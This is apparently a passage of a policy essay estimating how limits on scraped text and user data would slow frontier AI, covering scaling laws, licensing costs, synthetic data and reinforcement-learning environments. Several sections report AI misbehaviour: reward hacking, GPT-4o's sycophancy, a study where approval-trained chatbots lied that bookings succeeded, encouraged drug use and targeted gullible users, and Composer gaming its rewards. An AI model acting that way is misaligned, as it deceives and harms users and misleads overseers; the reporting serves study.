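In September 2026 the head of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used the time for alignment. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies and having the companies agree on limits, but he didn't ask for a limit on data.

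A limit that left 1.5 trillion tokens would delay models trained today by at most a quarter of a year. For a full year's delay, a law would have to leave only 0.15 to 0.4 trillion tokens, depending on how fast algorithms improve. The Common Pile, which anyone may use, is larger than that by itself. So even a rule that allowed only open-licence text would probably cause a delay of less than a year at first, although the delay could later exceed a year if the supply of text grew slowly.

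Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with an international agreement. None of the delays in the table is close to that long.

### Why these figures could be wrong

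The scaling laws come from small models. Hoffmann and colleagues used models with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so the worked cases extend their formula more than tenfold in size and fortyfold in text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice on how to divide compute between size and text, but the delay depends on how the loss changes, which is harder to predict. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on runs far beyond those used for fitting. The two had similar errors (2.46 and 2.32) when fitted to the full set of runs, but with a reduced set, the Chinchilla formula's error was 9.82 and the newer formula's was 1.57.

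Small errors in loss also become large errors in compute. If the loss above E in either worked case is wrong by 10 percent, the estimate of compute lost is wrong by a factor of about 1.7. That error is larger than the whole effect in the milder case, so the delay there could be anything from zero to six months. The harsher case is less sensitive in relative terms, but it relies more on the repetition formula.

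The formulas also treat every token as equally useful, but the open-licence experiments suggest that a strong limit would spare much of the text that teaches programming and science. If programming matters most for dangerous capabilities, the limit would delay those capabilities less than it delays improvements in average loss. It could delay skills that depend on specialist books or journals for longer.

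Perhaps the greatest weakness is the reliance on loss, when people worry about models that can carry out long tasks by themselves, such as breaking into a network or doing AI research. Kim and colleagues found that models with lower loss also did better on three sets of fairly easy questions, but that is weak evidence of how they would do on a task that takes a week.

Performance on long tasks depends heavily on reinforcement learning, which needs problems and ways to check answers more than it needs scraped text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, described reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, while models trained to reason kept improving. If pretraining now accounts for only half of the progress at the frontier, a ten-month delay in pretraining would delay the frontier by about five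 months. The delay could be longer, because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and can only reward what that model sometimes gets right. A much worse base model might get too little right to learn from.

### How much public text is left

A limit delays developers more when they are already short of text. To estimate how much text there is, Villalobos and colleagues started with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they arrived at a central estimate of 510 trillion for 2024, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the part most developers use, holds about 130 trillion.

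Villalobos and colleagues estimate that only 10 to 40 percent of web text, or about 50 to 200 trillion tokens, remains useful after filtering and removing duplicates. A training run on 20 trillion tokens already uses between a tenth and two-fifths of that. Training on the same text more than once increases the effective supply, and after both adjustments they estimate the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

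The largest training sets have grown about 2.4-fold a year. If this continues, developers will be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Overtraining by a factor of five, as in the worked cases, would make this happen about a year earlier. New text won't change these dates much, since Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows only 3 percent a year.

Good text may run out sooner. Caputo noted in early 2025 that leading models used around 15 trillion tokens, a small part of the estimated total, and that companies were apparently already having trouble. FAI reports that many of the most valuable unused datasets are proprietary, badly organised or hard to access. But Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to overcome the shortage with machine-written text, more efficient training and data from other fields, such as genetics.

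Under a strong limit, developers would already be short of data. Four passes over the 1.5 trillion tokens left would be about as useful as one pass over 6 trillion different tokens. At the rate training sets were growing, developers passed 6 trillion in about 2023, and Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion by 2024.

Weaker limits will also start to matter as developers use up the stock of unused text. Today a developer that loses 8 percent of its text to opt-outs can replace it with pages it hadn't yet used, but it won't be able to once it is training on everything available. Developers working in smaller languages are already in that position. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that 100 million tokens is a realistic amount of text to have left in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering one widely used web collection.

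## What could developers use in place of the missing text?

A developer that lost its scraped text could buy licences, pay people to write, have a model rewrite the text it still had, or train more on tasks with checkable answers. The richest companies can afford the licences, and rewriting works well as long as real text remains. Neither licensing nor rewriting replaces the ordinary web pages from which models learn everyday knowledge. Programming depends least on scraped text, because software can check the code a model writes.

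### Buying licences

AI companies have been signing deals with news publishers since 2023. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list kept by a public relations trade site, covers more than 40 deals but gives a price for only about one in five. Most of the prices come from press reports, which don't always agree. For Axel Springer's deal, PYMNTS's *Amazon to Pay NYT Up to $25 Million for AI Licensing* gives a total of $25 million to $30 million, while the price in Everything-PR's list adds up to $39 million.

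| Owner | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| News Corp | OpenAI | At least $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | About $13 million a year for three years |
| Financial Times | OpenAI | $5 million to $10 million a year |
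| Publisher of the Times of India | OpenAI | About $5 million a year |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million a year |

Together these eight deals cost roughly $210 million a year. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year, more than 3,000 times as much.

Some deals are never announced. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 91 public deals and reports a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there may be 50 to 100 private ones for every public one, which would mean about 4,500 to 9,100 private deals. At $3 million a year each, which is surely too high for the average deal, they would cost $14 billion to $27 billion a year, less than 4 percent of the four companies' planned spending.

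Licensing buys little text for the money. The Norwegian newspapers in the National Library's experiment contained 9 billion words, or about 12 billion tokens, so a developer would need around 80 collections of that size to reach a trillion tokens. Academic publishers may offer better value, since when Fan and colleagues added different kinds of text at the end of training, only medical text clearly helped. According to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, Microsoft agreed to pay the academic publisher Taylor & Francis over $10 million initially, with further payments through 2027.

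In many recent deals, developers pay to show current articles in a chatbot's answers, and these deals may not cover training. Anthropic's reported deal with the Associated Press, for example, is for live election results.

Current prices are also a poor guide to prices under a strong limit. A developer that thinks it can legally scrape a newspaper pays mainly for convenience, fresh articles and protection from lawsuits. If the developer needed the owner's permission, the owner could charge more, although one newspaper's text makes so little difference to a model that the developer could do without it.

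### Paying people to write

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write a model's training text from scratch. Kandpal and Raffel assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words cost $2.14 and a novel costs $150.

These figures are deliberately low, since hardly anyone can write a novel as fast as they can type. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 by the same method, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, nearly 400 times as much. Even so, Kandpal and Raffel found that the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run for every one of the 64 models they studied, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. For three of the ten companies they examined, the text for one model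 would have cost more than the company's annual revenue.

By this method, the 20 trillion tokens in the delay calculation, or about 15 trillion words, would cost $32 billion. A leading company could pay that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At the *Britannica*'s cost per word, the same amount of text would cost $12 trillion, which nobody could pay.

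Licensing the text could cost far less than either figure, because its authors have already written it. Some would probably accept a dollar for an old blog post, and others would refuse any sum. Finding them is the greater problem, because most web pages have no machine-readable record of who wrote them, as Kandpal and Raffel point out. At their rate, an average web page in Olmo 3's training data would earn its author about $2.30. If finding each author and processing the payment cost $10, administration for the 3.15 billion pages would cost about $32 billion, compared with only $7 billion for the writing.

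Developers could not commission new text on this scale, because writing 15 trillion words at 30 words a minute would take four million people a year of full-time typing. They do pay experts to write much smaller amounts for fine-tuning, but even at that scale they struggle to check that a person wrote the text. Barber and Denain, who surveyed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, quote a researcher who worries that contractors are "just using LLMs".

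### Rewriting the text that remains

Synthetic data is much cheaper than human writing. In the most successful method, a model rewrites an existing document, perhaps as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. A model trained on the same facts in several forms learns more than one trained repeatedly on a single version.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. Models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, if the training run was long enough. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text. The best share of rewritten text settled at about 30 percent.

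Their comparison probably overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the web text was unfiltered and rewriting removes junk much as a good filter would. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) started from carefully filtered educational pages instead. A model trained only on those pages averaged 11.8 points over 12 tests. When half of its text was pages from the same collection rewritten as maths problems with worked solutions, it averaged 15.3. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia gave only 13.1, so the format matters a good deal.

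Rewriting text takes little compute because the generator can be small. Niklaus and colleagues found that a generator with 1 billion parameters produced text about as useful as one with 27 billion, and Kang and colleagues found no benefit from using generators with more than 8 billion. A model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 1-billion-parameter generator could in theory write 20 trillion tokens with well under 1 percent of the compute needed to train a 200-billion-parameter model on them.

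But a strong limit would remove much of the web text that made up the other half or two-thirds of these mixtures. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) tested rewriting when real text is scarce. Yu and Xiong gave models of three sizes a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. A separate small model rewrote that text, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for writing well, staying faithful to the source and covering what the main model hadn't yet learned.

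The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 billion tokens of real text. Training on that text until the model stopped improving was as useful as training on 21.8 billion fresh tokens. Adding the rewritten versions raised this to 73.9 billion, 3.4 times as much. The gain was larger for the smaller models, at 3.7 times for the middle one and 5.2 times for the smallest, so it may shrink further in models of commercial size.

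Kim and colleagues estimated a gain of similar size from better training methods, so rewriting might shorten the delay by about as much. That assumes the gain holds for a model a hundred times larger, which nobody has shown. It is also unclear how much of the two gains would remain if a developer combined them.

Rewriting the available text did not replace all of the missing knowledge. The 2-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6 percent over nine tests, compared with 57.8 for a model trained on plenty of fresh web text. It was ahead on six tests of ordinary quiz questions, perhaps partly because many of the rewritten documents were questions and answers. It was behind on Winogrande, PIQA (71.1 to 73.5) and HellaSwag (53.9 to 56.5). HellaSwag and PIQA are also the tests on which models trained on open-licence text do worst. Rewriting a court opinion many times doesn't add the everyday knowledge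 it lacks, such as how to unblock a sink.

There is less evidence from larger models, and some of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports that models with 8 billion parameters scored 2.6 points higher when trained on the company's rewritten text than when trained on a rival synthetic collection.

### Invented textbooks and model collapse

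A generator can also write a textbook chapter from only a topic, which could supply unlimited text, but the results are worse. Kang and colleagues gave a generator keywords from web pages and had it write textbooks. Models trained only on these textbooks had a notably higher loss than models trained on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks did better than web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two-thirds did worse. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, Cosmopedia, a public collection of generated textbooks, scored 10.3, below the filtered web pages.

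In their textbook results, Kang and colleagues see signs of model collapse, a decline in quality when models learn from the output of other models. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model trained on this text writes a thousand sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, a second model trained only on those sentences will learn nothing about the disease. *Context Collapse* describes the same outcome on a larger scale, with rare events disappearing and the model's behaviour becoming much narrower.

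According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), model collapse is inevitable if each generation of models trains only on the output of the last, and it usually appears within a few generations when too little fresh real data comes in. Adding synthetic text to the real text, rather than replacing it, reduces the problem.

Mistakes in the synthetic text matter too. Before special training, the generator that Yu and Xiong used gave wrong or unsupported answers in 57 percent of its question-and-answer texts. After they trained it with a reward for faithfulness, 96 percent of these texts were faithful to the source. For fine-tuning, *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes having a strong labeller supply a verified answer to every synthetic question, and training each new model on all the verified examples collected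 so far.

Some theorists think even a little synthetic text can harm a model. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. Kang and colleagues reply that such proofs concern highly simplified models, and that their own models clearly benefited from training data that was one-third rewritten text. But they tested only one generation of models, so their results can't rule out a slow decline over many generations.

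A restricted developer could avoid the worst of this by keeping all of its licensed and open-licence text in every training run.

### Where the generator learned to write

The generators in these experiments were themselves trained on scraped text. Yu and Xiong rewrote documents with a small Allen Institute model and used a judge trained on labels from Google's Gemini. Kang and colleagues used a model from the French company Mistral. Under a strong limit, somebody would have to decide whether text from such a model counts as licensed.

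If the law allows training on the output of models that predate it, a company could use its older models to generate text containing much of what they learned, and train the next model on that. Developers would then lose the original pages but keep a good part of their content. If the law doesn't allow this, the company would first have to train a model on permitted text alone and use that to generate the data.

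Using Comma, the open-licence model, for rewriting looks feasible, because it has 7 billion parameters and a generator needs only 1 to 8 billion. Comma would need fine-tuning to follow instructions, but a company could pay people to write the examples. It would still be limited to the information in its training text, so it could explain a chemistry paper in five different ways but couldn't replace hobby forums that nobody had licensed.

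Training on a stronger model's answers recovers more of the lost knowledge. By imitating the answers, the weaker model picks up some of the stronger model's skill without seeing the text the stronger model learned from. Olmo 3's developers used answers from DeepSeek R1 this way. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Chinese laboratories save some of their scarce compute by harvesting the outputs of American models.

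Imitating a better model is mainly a way to catch up, because the company with the best model has no better one to imitate. That company can instead let its own model try a hard problem many times and train the next model on the attempts that succeed. It needs a reliable way to tell which attempts those are.

### One coding task, from construction to reward

Reinforcement learning environments provide such checks. Barber and Denain explain how companies build them. As an invented example, suppose an open-source calendar program used to put 29 February in the wrong years, and an engineer wants to turn that bug into a training task.

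She takes the program's repository (its files and their history) as it stood just before somebody fixed the bug. She packs it into a container, a self-contained copy of the software where a model can read and edit files and run commands. She prompts the model to correct the leap years. Her grader is a set of tests. Some fail because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. Others already pass and must still pass afterward, so that the model can't succeed with a fix that breaks other parts of the calendar.

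Then she looks for ways a model could cheat. If the repository's history still includes the later fix, a model can find and copy it, so she deletes the fix from the history. Getting a high score without doing the task is called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain surveyed consistently treated preventing it as a top concern. One founder said preventing it takes "many many iterations".

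Next she checks the difficulty by having the developer's model attempt the task 64 times. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so another engineer tries it without seeing the solution. Suppose 4 of the 64 attempts pass. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, for an average of about 0.06. Training then makes the steps in the four successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failures slightly less likely. Once about 45 of the 64 attempts succeed, the developer may replace the task with harder ones.

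None of this uses text from newspapers or novels. The calendar program has an open licence, and a company could also write its own. Developers can later reuse successful attempts as midtraining text, so environments produce some of the data that a restricted developer would be short of.

But the model must already succeed at the task occasionally. Several of the people surveyed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Developers can help a weaker model reach that rate by first fine-tuning it on good solutions.

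### What environments cost

A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, and an especially complex programming task can cost $20,000. Environments for office work cost more because somebody has to build a copy of the software. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI bought hundreds to train an agent and can reuse them for later models. A good copy of the workplace chat program Slack can cost around $300,000.

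The compute used to train on a task can cost more than the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. The attempt length was a projection. Mechanize builds RL environments, so it benefits if buyers decide not to economise on them.

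Expert time is another large cost. According to Dagher, the data company Mercor assembled 256 professionals, including former bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers with almost 13 years' experience on average. They spent five to ten days building simulated firms, with files and working software, for agents to practise in.

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That would buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each and is nearly five times the annual cost of the eight licence deals. The figure shows how much developers will pay for data they can't scrape, but it doesn't prove that environments are worth more than text, since developers get most of their text free.

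A restricted developer could afford to spend more, because $1 billion is a fortieth of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a year. It is less clear that suppliers could keep up. They told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but that managing them and checking their work is the main obstacle to growth.

### How much progress came from reinforcement learning

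Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much recent progress came from reinforcement learning and how much from more or better text. Laboratories change both at once and keep the details secret.

Indirect evidence suggests that reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of recent progress in programming and mathematics. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, which learned from maths and coding problems with checkable answers, and companies have since extended the method to other kinds of work. Epoch AI argues that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of computing at the time of use let them do before, but says the evidence on how the gains grow with scale is thin. A reasonable guess is that reinforcement learning produced half or more of the progress in programming since o1, but its share is uncertain because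 midtraining and filtering also improved over that period.

The share is probably smaller where answers are hard to check. A program can pass its tests and still be badly designed, and no test can show whether a condolence letter is tactful. Skills also don't always carry over from one kind of task to another. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

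### What a strong limit would leave

How much a developer could replace depends on whether the law requires a licence or allows only open-licence text.

| Substitute | If the law requires a licence | If the law allows only open-licence text | What stays missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers' text | Available | Not available | Most ordinary web pages |
| Newly commissioned text | Available | Available if the developer releases it openly | Enough volume for pretraining |
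| Rewriting by a generator trained on permitted text | Available | Available | Facts absent from the permitted text |
| Output of older or rival models | Depends on whether the law covers model output | Depends on whether the law covers model output | A stronger model for the leader to imitate |
| RL environments | Available | Mostly available | Work that nobody can check reliably |

The substitutes still allowed under either rule work best for programming, mathematics and technical subjects, where open-licence text is already strongest. A developer could therefore recover much of what it needs for an AI that writes software or does research, but its models would remain worse at everyday matters.

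The strongest developers still depend on scraped works, but mostly on those they already have. Each new base model trains largely on the accumulated text of the past few decades, and a year of new web pages adds little to it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) states that the internet is increasingly full of model-written text, which makes new pages less useful. A chatbot can look up licensed articles on current events without training on them.

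A ban on new scraping alone would probably have little effect on these companies for several years. A rule that also covered their existing copies would affect them far more, because they would have to build their next base model without most of the web.

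## How do limits on user data differ from limits on scraped works?

A ban on new scraping would take years to affect the leading developers, but a limit on user data could cut off the useful part almost at once, because user data arrives every day and soon goes out of date. The few published experiments suggest that models trained without user data would be worse at giving people the answers they want, but not much less knowledgeable. They might also flatter people less.

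### How a chat becomes training data

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern that most assistants still follow. OpenAI learned what people wanted from a sample of the prompts customers had sent to earlier models. Contractors wrote good answers to some of these prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its model on those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

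A reward model gives each answer a numerical score. If two answers score a and b, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). People should therefore prefer an answer that scores 2 to one that scores 1 about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's actual choices as closely as possible. The developer can then score millions of new answers without asking anybody.

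For InstructGPT, customers supplied the questions and paid contractors judged the answers. Companies with popular products can now get both from their users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that user ratings cost the company nothing. But these ratings are usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, and the InstructGPT method needs comparisons between answers. Researchers have therefore designed other methods that learn from single answers marked good or bad. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's reward signals take several things into account, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

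Many people don't use a button to rate an answer but show what they think of it in their next message, such as "No, I meant for a gas oven". *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes two ways to use these conversations. In one, a model rewrites the answer to address the complaint, and the developer trains on the original and the rewrite as a preference pair. In the other, a reward model ranks new answers using a profile of the user drawn from earlier conversations.

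People correct coding agents even more often. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users push back on the agent's work in nearly half of turns, while the agents ask for clarification in only about 3 percent. A session can also become a training task, because the record may include the starting files, the request and the code the user kept, though an engineer would still have to write tests for it.

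### Silence as permission

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a typical opt-out. Under a policy that took effect on 24 April 2026, GitHub trains on interactions from free and individual paid accounts unless the user opts out. The data include prompts, suggestions that the user accepted or changed, the code around the cursor, file names and ratings. GitHub doesn't train on stored private repositories, but it may train on code from one while the owner is using Copilot there. Business accounts are exempt, so GitHub already trains without the records of much professional work.

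ChatGPT users have also been able to opt out of training on their conversations since April 2023, but they have to find the setting. In August 2025 Anthropic asked consumer users of Claude to choose whether it could train on their chats, but the pop-up for existing users had the switch already turned on, so people who clicked "Accept" without reading gave permission. European privacy law doesn't treat a pre-ticked box as consent. A law requiring opt-in would have to regulate the default setting as well as require companies to ask, or they could comply and still collect data from most of the people who pay no attention.

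Cursor, which makes a program for writing code with AI, trains its Composer model on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor releases a version to customers, collects billions of tokens from their interactions and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, runs tests to make sure the new version isn't worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

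### What user data adds to performance

The clearest experiment uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of examples that came from the Arena. The other examples came from a private collection of instructions, multilingual text, mathematics and code. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users.

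| Share of examples from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 23.5 percent | 66.5 |
| 30 percent | 42.7 percent | 64.4 |
| 70 percent | 49.9 percent | 65.9 |

Arena data more than doubled the win rate, while the exam scores fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the data made the model better suited to the Arena but not better in general. They say the site's users lean towards software developers, and mention a sample of 33,000 requests with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Many of the authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how the site treated its models, though this experiment doesn't depend on those complaints.

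A chatbot company would probably be happy with this result, because it wants to suit its own customers. The result is less encouraging for anyone trying to slow dangerous capabilities by restricting data, because a model that answers *Star Trek* questions the way fans like is no closer to doing AI research.

The first 30 percent of Arena data produced nearly three-quarters of the total gain, so a developer that lost half of its user data might lose much less than half of the benefit. Singh and colleagues add that a developer can benefit without training on the requests. It can use them to decide how to mix its other data or to write synthetic examples that resemble them. A fairly small sample would be enough for either purpose.

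A newer result suggests that training on conversations can also improve general ability. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Olmo 3's developers used. The method needed no ratings. It split the conversations into about 50,000 examples, each containing the conversation so far, the chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Training on these examples raised scores on two tests of chat quality, one test of instruction-following, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

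According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), WildChat gathered a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who opted in to sharing their data. A strong limit on user data wouldn't prevent anyone from repeating this, and a large company could offer far more generous terms.

For coding agents, the best figures come from companies describing their own products. Cursor gave some customers a version of Composer 1.5 trained on live use and gave others the existing version. Jackson and colleagues report that the newly trained version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and that its users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13 percent less often. GitHub reports that training on the interactions of Microsoft employees led users to accept Copilot's suggestions more often in several languages, but it gives no figure.

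Cursor's gains from user data are small, though the model had already learned from simulated coding tasks and the company can repeat the process several times a day. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in coding at a much lower price. Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, a strong model whose Chinese developer, Moonshot, had published the weights, and Cursor also trains its models further on code and simulated tasks, so user data should not get most of the credit for these results. Apparently, no frontier company has published a test of how much worse its model would be without user data.

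### Intentions and approval

A base model may be able to explain how to descale a kettle but respond to a question about it with three more questions, because a forum page might continue that way. Preference data trains the model to answer the question. This is a modest kind of alignment, but it was the purpose of InstructGPT, and people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 even when the fine-tuned model was much smaller.

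Replying to Barnett's post, Jsevillamol expected alignment to need mainly scores and direct feedback, which copyright law barely restricts. If so, limiting user data threatens alignment more than limiting scraped works. Users also know things that paid raters don't. For example, a rater can judge whether a letter to a landlord is clear and polite, but only the tenant knows what the letter was meant to achieve and whether it worked.

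But people can approve of an answer that is bad for them. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A person who shows a chatbot a bad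 business plan may well prefer praise to a warning, and they rate the response before they know how the plan turns out.

Users influenced both the update's training and the decision to release it. A small number tried it first and seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. An opt-in rule for training wouldn't have prevented the mistake in the release decision, because a company can compare two versions of a product without training on the results.

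User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem within two days. A privacy rule that kept companies from examining feedback at all would remove the temptation to train on it, but it would also remove this warning.

### Teaching a model to find the gullible

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much harm the ratings did. Williams and colleagues tested the effect of approval more directly. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and had other models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained Llama to write more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

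They did this in four situations. Some simulated users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some were undecided about a harmful action. Others wanted to hear that their political views were right, or asked the chatbot to book a ticket. The booking software always failed, but users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The chatbot falsely told users that their bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement, and left out the drawbacks of harmful actions when users were undecided. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

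In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made most users in the drug-use conversations sensible. The chatbot learned to target the rest, even when they were only 2 percent of the total, and behaved normally with the sensible ones.

A small minority can have this effect because the model can treat users differently. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse and the other 9,800 punish it. Encouraging everyone would lose far more approval than it gained, but encouraging only the 200 gains their approval and loses none, so training pushes the model to distinguish the two groups. Adding more users who punish the encouragement doesn't remove that incentive.

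Two remedies did little. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's safety scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Having another model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

These experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real users. Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that determined the simulated users' feedback, and the vulnerable users came with descriptions that hinted at their gullibility, which made them easy to identify. A company would also combine ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI does. But a chatbot with access to months of a user's conversations also has many hints about how gullible that user is.

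Cursor has seen milder versions of the same problem with real customers. It at first ignored training examples in which Composer issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the rewards. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. That is probably truer of code, which has to run, than of advice about a marriage.

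### Could paid raters or models replace users?

Paid raters could replace most ordinary user ratings at a price large companies could easily afford. Olmo 3 used 200,000 pairs of answers, and judging that many would cost $1 million if each pair took six minutes and a rater cost $50 an hour. Raters can also check facts and follow written guidelines, so they are less likely than users to reward answers that are pleasant but false.

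Paid raters aren't immune to flattery, however. Williams and colleagues cite research in which training on paid raters' judgements led models to mislead the raters about facts and code. Replacing users with contractors would therefore reduce flattery but not eliminate it.

Long tasks are harder to hand to raters. An expert may need several hours to judge whether an agent spent five hours well, while the person who requested the work has to inspect it anyway. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such tasks to be less frequent but more informative, because the user judges a complete result. If this is right, user data will become more valuable as agents take on longer jobs.

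Models can also act as judges. *Arena Learning* (2024) replaced Chatbot Arena's human voters with simulated contests between models and trained on the results. Over several rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of standard tests rose from 57.75 to 68.08. The method kept only examples that exposed the model's weaknesses, so the number used for fine-tuning fell from 30,000 in one round to 7,800 in a later one. Olmo 3's preference pairs also needed no human judges.

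These methods work well for transferring knowledge from one model to another. They are worse at discovering what people want, because the judge model's preferences carry over to the model being trained. They also miss users who change their minds halfway through, or who object that their colleagues won't understand a solution that passes every test. Jackson and colleagues say that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it.

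Researchers are also trying to simulate users. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes a system that turns a recorded coding session into an artificial user who can work with a different agent. The artificial user has to respond to things the original agent never did, while still objecting to what the real user would have objected to. In one test, 16 people supplied their own sessions and reviewed replays with three different agents. Every such simulator has to start from a real session, so developers need fewer users but still need some.

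If a limit on user data allowed opt-in, developers could still pay raters for everyday judgements and use data from consenting users to calibrate the simulators. Under a complete ban, they would have only contractors and employees, who may not behave like customers.

### Privacy law and the right to object

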